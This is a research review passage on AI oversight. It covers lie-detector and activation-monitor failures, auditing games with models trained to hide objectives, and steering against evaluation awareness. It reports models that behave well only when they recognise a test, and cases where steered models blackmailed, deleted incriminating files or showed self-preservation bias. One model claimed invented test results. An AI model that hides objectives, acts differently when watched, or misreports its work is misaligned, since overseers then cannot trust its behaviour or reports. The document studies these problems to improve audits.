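A detector can do well on lies that a prompt requests and still miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated requested lies from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but scored only 0.53 to 0.72 on uninstructed lies.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what eight earlier linear detectors were reading. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' answers with truthful ones. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then put both answers after the character's prompt.

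In another test, the right answer broke an instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and reply in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for three of the earlier detectors and a new one in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Detector's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
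| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means that the detector has a strong signal but ranks the answers in reverse. The first three detectors apparently tracked obedience to instructions, which usually coincides with truth in their training data. This failure can occur even when the direction isn't idle, because models presumably use information about whether they are following instructions. A direction can therefore be faithful and still detect lies badly because it carries the wrong feature.

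von Klinski and colleagues designed the new detector's training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on that test is unsurprising. Its improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence. In Gemma 4, the detector based on "Did you lie?" passed all three of their tests for misleading correlations almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers with the same prompt. Passing tests for known correlations therefore doesn't rule out unknown ones.

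Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested whether a subspace that controls a model's output makes a better monitor on unfamiliar data. In two models that judged whether programs were correct, they used DAS to find a subspace that controlled the verdict, then used readings from it to predict whether the verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this beat the best method without a causal step by an average of 0.04 AUROC when the programming language changed. The advantage didn't appear consistently in gpt-oss-20b, or when the type of programming problem changed.

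### Checks on a monitor

The most direct check is to test a monitor on data that break the correlations in its training set. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) weakens, removes or reverses such a correlation and measures both detection and steering on the resulting data. This test can expose a detector that relies on the wrong feature, whether or not the model uses that feature.

Developers also need to recheck a monitor whenever the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear monitors on two models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a monitor's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, but fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%. For the monitor of harmful requests, the median loss in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median loss in the share of harmful requests caught at a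 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points.

Retraining recovered most of the lost performance, and realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any new labels. The signal was evidently still present, but in a different direction. This doesn't show that the updated model still uses the signal, because Duan's labels described the prompts and not the model's behaviour. Developers need new examples of the updated model's behaviour to find out whether a monitor still predicts it.

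A third check compares the monitor with the directions that later layers read. In an MLP layer, a developer can split each reading into its null-space and row-space contributions. If nearly all of the reading comes from the null space, the monitor depends on a correlation with something the layer doesn't pass on. In the residual stream, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the regression penalty that makes interventions along the detector's direction work best. This may lower accuracy somewhat on familiar data, as it did in their small transformer, so a developer might run this detector alongside one chosen for accuracy and investigate when they start to disagree.

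Sometimes a single direction passes every test. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction that most affects the name-copying heads' attention also separates the two name orders well. Makelov and colleagues could find it because Wang and colleagues had already identified those heads. The studies of deception monitors had no comparable information about which components use the state the monitors were meant to detect.

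## Audits for hidden objectives

Unlike a developer steering a model, an auditor looking for a hidden objective needs conclusions that hold when nobody intervenes. An intervention can raise a false alarm by creating the behaviour it seems to reveal. It can also give false reassurance by suppressing a behaviour through a pathway that is absent in deployment, so the result won't hold there.

Steering can easily produce false alarms. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a steering vector that comes from one narrow task but makes models misbehave broadly. An auditor who saw only the steered answers might think that the model already had harmful aims. In the experiment reported in a forum post, *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, adding either of two directions changed how often a model cheated, but subtracting directions trained to detect cheating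 didn't reduce it. We would expect this pattern if the added directions affected cheating through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. However, each condition had only 30 to 50 samples, so the experiment could have missed reductions of less than about 20 percentage points.

### Auditing games

Researchers can count an auditor's errors only if they know what the model is hiding. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden objective into a model and other groups try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend) and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective.

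Some techniques from that game need no access to the model's activations. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and another has it continue raw text outside the chat format. Both may reveal things the model has learned not to say as an assistant.

Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI developer Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training made them less likely to reveal the behaviour when asked.

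The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
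| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose beginning the auditor supplies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked through text alone. Five others used the model's activations, three by reading them and two by steering. On the models that were easiest to audit, these five raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

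Reading activations helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 investigations through chat alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. With activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent succeeded in 14.

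In the investigation of AI regulation, the agent got a lead from the reading and confirmed it by questioning the model without any intervention. This check is a useful safeguard against illusory directions. A misleading direction can waste the auditor's time, but it can't produce a false accusation if the auditor accepts as evidence only behaviour that the unaltered model shows.

Steering towards honesty gave the agent false leads. The vector came from the difference between honest and dishonest responses, and steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment. The agent noticed that steered and unsteered answers differed, and wasted its effort investigating these confessions.

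*AuditBench* probably understates this problem. Nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without affecting the score. Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report one in a model that has none.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Auditors also use steering to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Developers often measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by counting how often a model mentions being tested, which misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with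 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

An auditor can instead try to suppress the recognition and see what the model does. This requires more than ordinary steering, because the steered behaviour has to match what the unsteered model would do in deployment.

Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. The model treated any interaction with one fictional company as an evaluation. Because the researchers had chosen the deployment behaviour, they could check whether steering recovered it. Steering towards deployment reduced the use of type hints.

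Donnelly and colleagues trained a more general test model from Qwen3.5-27B. It adds the symbol § to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but seldom mentions in words that it has done so. They steered it with a vector from Hua and colleagues' work, computed from contrasting descriptions of evaluation and deployment. The first four columns of the table show how often § appeared. The last column shows how well the same vector predicted § when they read it just before the model began to reason, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

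| Test set | No steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment | Prompt says it is not an evaluation | Reading (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% | – |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 0.931 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | – |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.494 |
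| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.477 |

This vector steered better than the others tested, but as a detector it did no better than chance on three of four test sets. Its better result on the fourth, BBH, is misleading because the first word of the prompt alone predicts § with an AUROC of 0.973.

The poor readings don't prove that the direction is illusory. It came from prompts that stated whether the model was being evaluated, and it may represent that information accurately. Without such a statement, the test model mostly relies on exam-like features of a question, such as its answer format, which the direction may not track. Donnelly and colleagues also steered at six layers but read from only one. Still, an auditor couldn't use successful steering as evidence that this direction shows when the model recognises a test.

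The MMLU row shows how an audit could give false reassurance. Steering towards deployment left § in 90.6% of answers, while a single sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated it. If an auditor steered an ordinary model this way and it still behaved well, the steering might have failed to stop it from detecting the test, and there would be no symbol to reveal the failure.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the effects of such steering also vary between models. Steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, while other models responded differently. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a bias towards self-preservation in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Suppressing awareness hardly changed the bias, but steering towards awareness reduced it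 from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's unsteered responses, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. In that case, the drop to 39.9% shows what the model does when an intervention makes it act as though it were being tested.

### What developers have reported

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report published with the model, applies the method to a commercial system. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it had a chance to misbehave. The model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said that it was being tested. Anthropic then suppressed 14 vectors one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation.

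Suppressing any of the vectors made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, but most had an effect of 1–5% or none. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files, which it had emphatically refused to do without steering. Steering along ten random autoencoder features caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misaligned actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

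In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases, compared with none before. In a test involving financial crimes, there were still none. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and that the lack of a larger effect was a positive sign of genuine alignment. The second conclusion is weaker because, although mentions of testing fell, Donnelly and colleagues showed with their test model that a model can still recognise tests without saying so.

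Anthropic also considered whether its vectors combined evaluation awareness with something else. If a vector averaged a direction for awareness with one for ethical behaviour, suppressing it would cause misbehaviour even if awareness played no part. Such a vector would resemble an illusory direction, except that the model might use the direction for ethical behaviour all the time. Anthropic thought such a mixture unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features referred to good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out.

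Other experiments suggest that such mixtures occur. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits a direction that distinguishes evaluation from deployment into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing an action. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming-related features.

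A discussion of the forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* gives a more detailed example. The original vector, which represented being assessed by an automated grader instead of a human, raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33. A commenter split the vector into two parts and found that the part representing who was assessing the answer raised the score to 42, while the part representing what was being assessed lowered it to 13. A random vector gave 24. The commenter described the analysis as rushed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a single vector can evidently contain parts with opposite effects.

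Later cards continued these experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one, apparently for Claude Opus 4.6. One vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (released in April 2026), reports that suppressing related vectors made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

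### What random vectors can rule out

Steering with a random vector of the same size is a good test of whether any strong push would have had the same effect. An early experiment in *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, another forum post, would have led to a false discovery without this control. Steering appeared to suppress blackmail, but the random vector suppressed it just as much by disrupting the model in general.

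The controls for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide similar evidence that the misaligned actions didn't come from disruption alone. They are less convincing for the four vectors that came from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic matched the random features to the size of the chosen autoencoder features and didn't standardise the size of those four. There were also only ten controls. If one random feature in ten could cause misaligned actions, there would be about a 35% chance that a sample of ten included none of them. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result, since several of the chosen vectors had an effect.

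Comparing against more random vectors still wouldn't rule out an illusory direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything that affects the output. Suppose we expand the toy network from three units to 5,000 by adding units that have no effect on the output. A push of length one in a random direction then typically changes the output by about 0.03. A push of the same length changes it by 1 along the faithful third unit and by 1.41 along the illusory direction. Both effects are more than 30 times the random one, so we can't use the random control to tell the two directions apart.

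Gradient descent selects a direction for its effect, which gives that direction a further advantage over a random one. Any direction found by a successful search will therefore pass the test, whether it acts through the model's usual mechanism or a dormant pathway.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured in *SteerCheck* how weak a test random controls provide. They studied a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, and adjusted every control so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the vector. But their cosine similarities with the vector had a standard deviation of only 0.014, so the test compared it almost entirely with unrelated directions.

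They also tried a stricter control. The steering vector is an average of differences between paired examples, and they rebuilt it 320 times after randomly reversing the sign of each difference. Four of these vectors had a larger effect than the original, which was enough for the original to fail their preset threshold. All four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the original, so they pointed in largely the same direction and couldn't show much about its meaning. The random vectors also showed little about its meaning, because they were too different from the original.

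Vectors built in the same way from an irrelevant contrast may be a better comparison than random vectors. Smith's AI-written news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried this while trying to replicate Anthropic's method. A vector built from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say that it was being tested. If this second-hand account is accurate, a larger effect than random vectors have is weak evidence that a vector works by changing the model's awareness of being tested.

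The control for a direction found by optimisation should include the same search. An auditor could search for a direction that makes the model pursue an objective it certainly lacks. If this search succeeds as often as the search for the suspected objective, the original success is weak evidence about the model's aims. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar control when they searched in an MLP layer with random weights.

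The vectors in the system cards are probably less vulnerable to this problem because they come from prompts or autoencoder features, not from a search for misbehaviour. The difference in activations between two prompts is small along any direction that hardly varies. But Anthropic tuned the steering strength to maximise visible effects while keeping the text coherent. And in Grant and colleagues' small network, adding an average difference can activate a unit that the target class never uses.

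### Evidence from the unaltered model

Anthropic recognised that suppressing a feature couldn't by itself show what the feature normally does. It also found that the "Fake or suspicious content" feature had become more active in the artificial scenarios during training, and that suppressing this feature made misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic inferred that the increased activity was probably one reason misbehaviour in these tests had declined.

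This is reasonable evidence, but an illusory direction would also produce both findings. The inference is even harder with a sparse autoencoder, because it detects a feature with one direction and steers with another. But these features are in the residual stream, where an illusory direction is less likely than inside an MLP layer.

So Anthropic also tested whether the features could predict behaviour without any intervention. It used 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, because the final version produced too few that didn't mention being tested. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Their predictions were even worse when Anthropic measured them on the prompts alone. The features may therefore play a part in ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of why the model misbehaves in one case and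 not another.

By September 2026, Anthropic was putting more emphasis on reading activations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes an investigation with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. An AI investigator compared the explanations with what the model had said. Monitoring had already flagged most of the conversations, and most came from an early version of the model. The card's section on the model's internals reports no steering against evaluation awareness.

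In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a game and claimed that the new version had won its test runs. The explanations described these results as invented, and the conversation supports that reading because the model had no tool for running code. In another, the model gave appropriate support to a user who had become dependent on it, while the explanations described the conversation as an exercise for a grader. An auditor can't check this reading the same way because no grader appears in the conversation. Anthropic found no indication of significant misalignment in these cases.

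Reading can't activate a dormant pathway, but it can still mislead an auditor. In Donnelly and colleagues' test model, none of the three kinds of reading tool reliably predicted when § would appear. At the best position, the best detector of each kind had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four test sets. These tools were derived from the model before its special training, as an auditor's might be. But an auditor would usually also have to find awareness that the model hasn't stated, without knowing that a § would confirm it.

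### Finding a rank-one edit

An audit may also need to determine whether someone has changed the model's weights. The pathway that a rank-one edit creates is a real part of the edited model, not an illusion, but an auditor who finds it would be wrong to conclude that the original model also used it.

An auditor who has the original weights W can find the edit simply by subtracting W from the edited weights W + ab^T, which leaves ab^T. Every row of ab^T is a multiple of b, the input direction that activates the edit, and every column is a multiple of a, the direction the edit adds to the output.

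*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents a method for auditors who have only the edited weights. It aims to recover the new answer that an edit installs, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower's location. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues made 600 ROME edits with known answers. They put each edited matrix into the model, gave the model five fixed, meaningless tokens, and trained the other weights in the matrix's layer so that the model would output the new answer. Only the edited matrix varied between examples, so the model had to learn to get the answer from it.

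The method identified the answers of new edits 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 96.5% in Llama 3 8B. For types of fact not in the training set, the figures were 99.7% and 91.2%. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to how strongly ROME promotes the new answer.

The same excess makes many edits reversible. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest part of an edited matrix was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing this part restored the original next word for 87% of edited facts. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several of the largest parts, so removing one restored only 5% of the original answers. Removing 15 restored 80%, with no visible loss on six language tests.

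These removals can also help show whether an edit exists. When Youssef and colleagues removed between zero and 15 parts from GPT-J and had it continue ordinary text, the edited model gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36, so this is a rough test.

A method that finds edits may not find hidden objectives. These experiments concern changes to facts, and the decoder needs examples of similar edits. The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* came from rank-64 changes, which probably wouldn't appear as one unusually large part of one matrix. An auditor who finds a rank-one edit should also look for text that activates it, since ordinary test prompts may never mention its subject.

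### Whether a dormant pathway has misled an audit

Nobody appears to have shown that a published audit failed because of a dormant pathway. The closest case is honesty steering in *AuditBench*, which made models admit to misalignment they didn't have. But *AuditBench* doesn't trace how the vector caused these admissions. The vector may have made the models more likely to confess in general, through directions they use in ordinary conversations.

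The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because nobody knows a commercial model's true aims well enough to check an audit's conclusion. Anthropic also says it doesn't yet understand the mechanisms behind the effects it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers could test the risk by adding pathways like Liu and Chen's to the models in *AuditBench* and to some models with no hidden behaviour. Some pathways would produce signs of a false objective when an auditor steered the model, and others would suppress a real one. The researchers could then repeat each audit with the pathways switched off. A dormant pathway would have caused a false alarm if a false accusation disappeared, or false reassurance if the auditor found a hidden behaviour only in the repeat audit.
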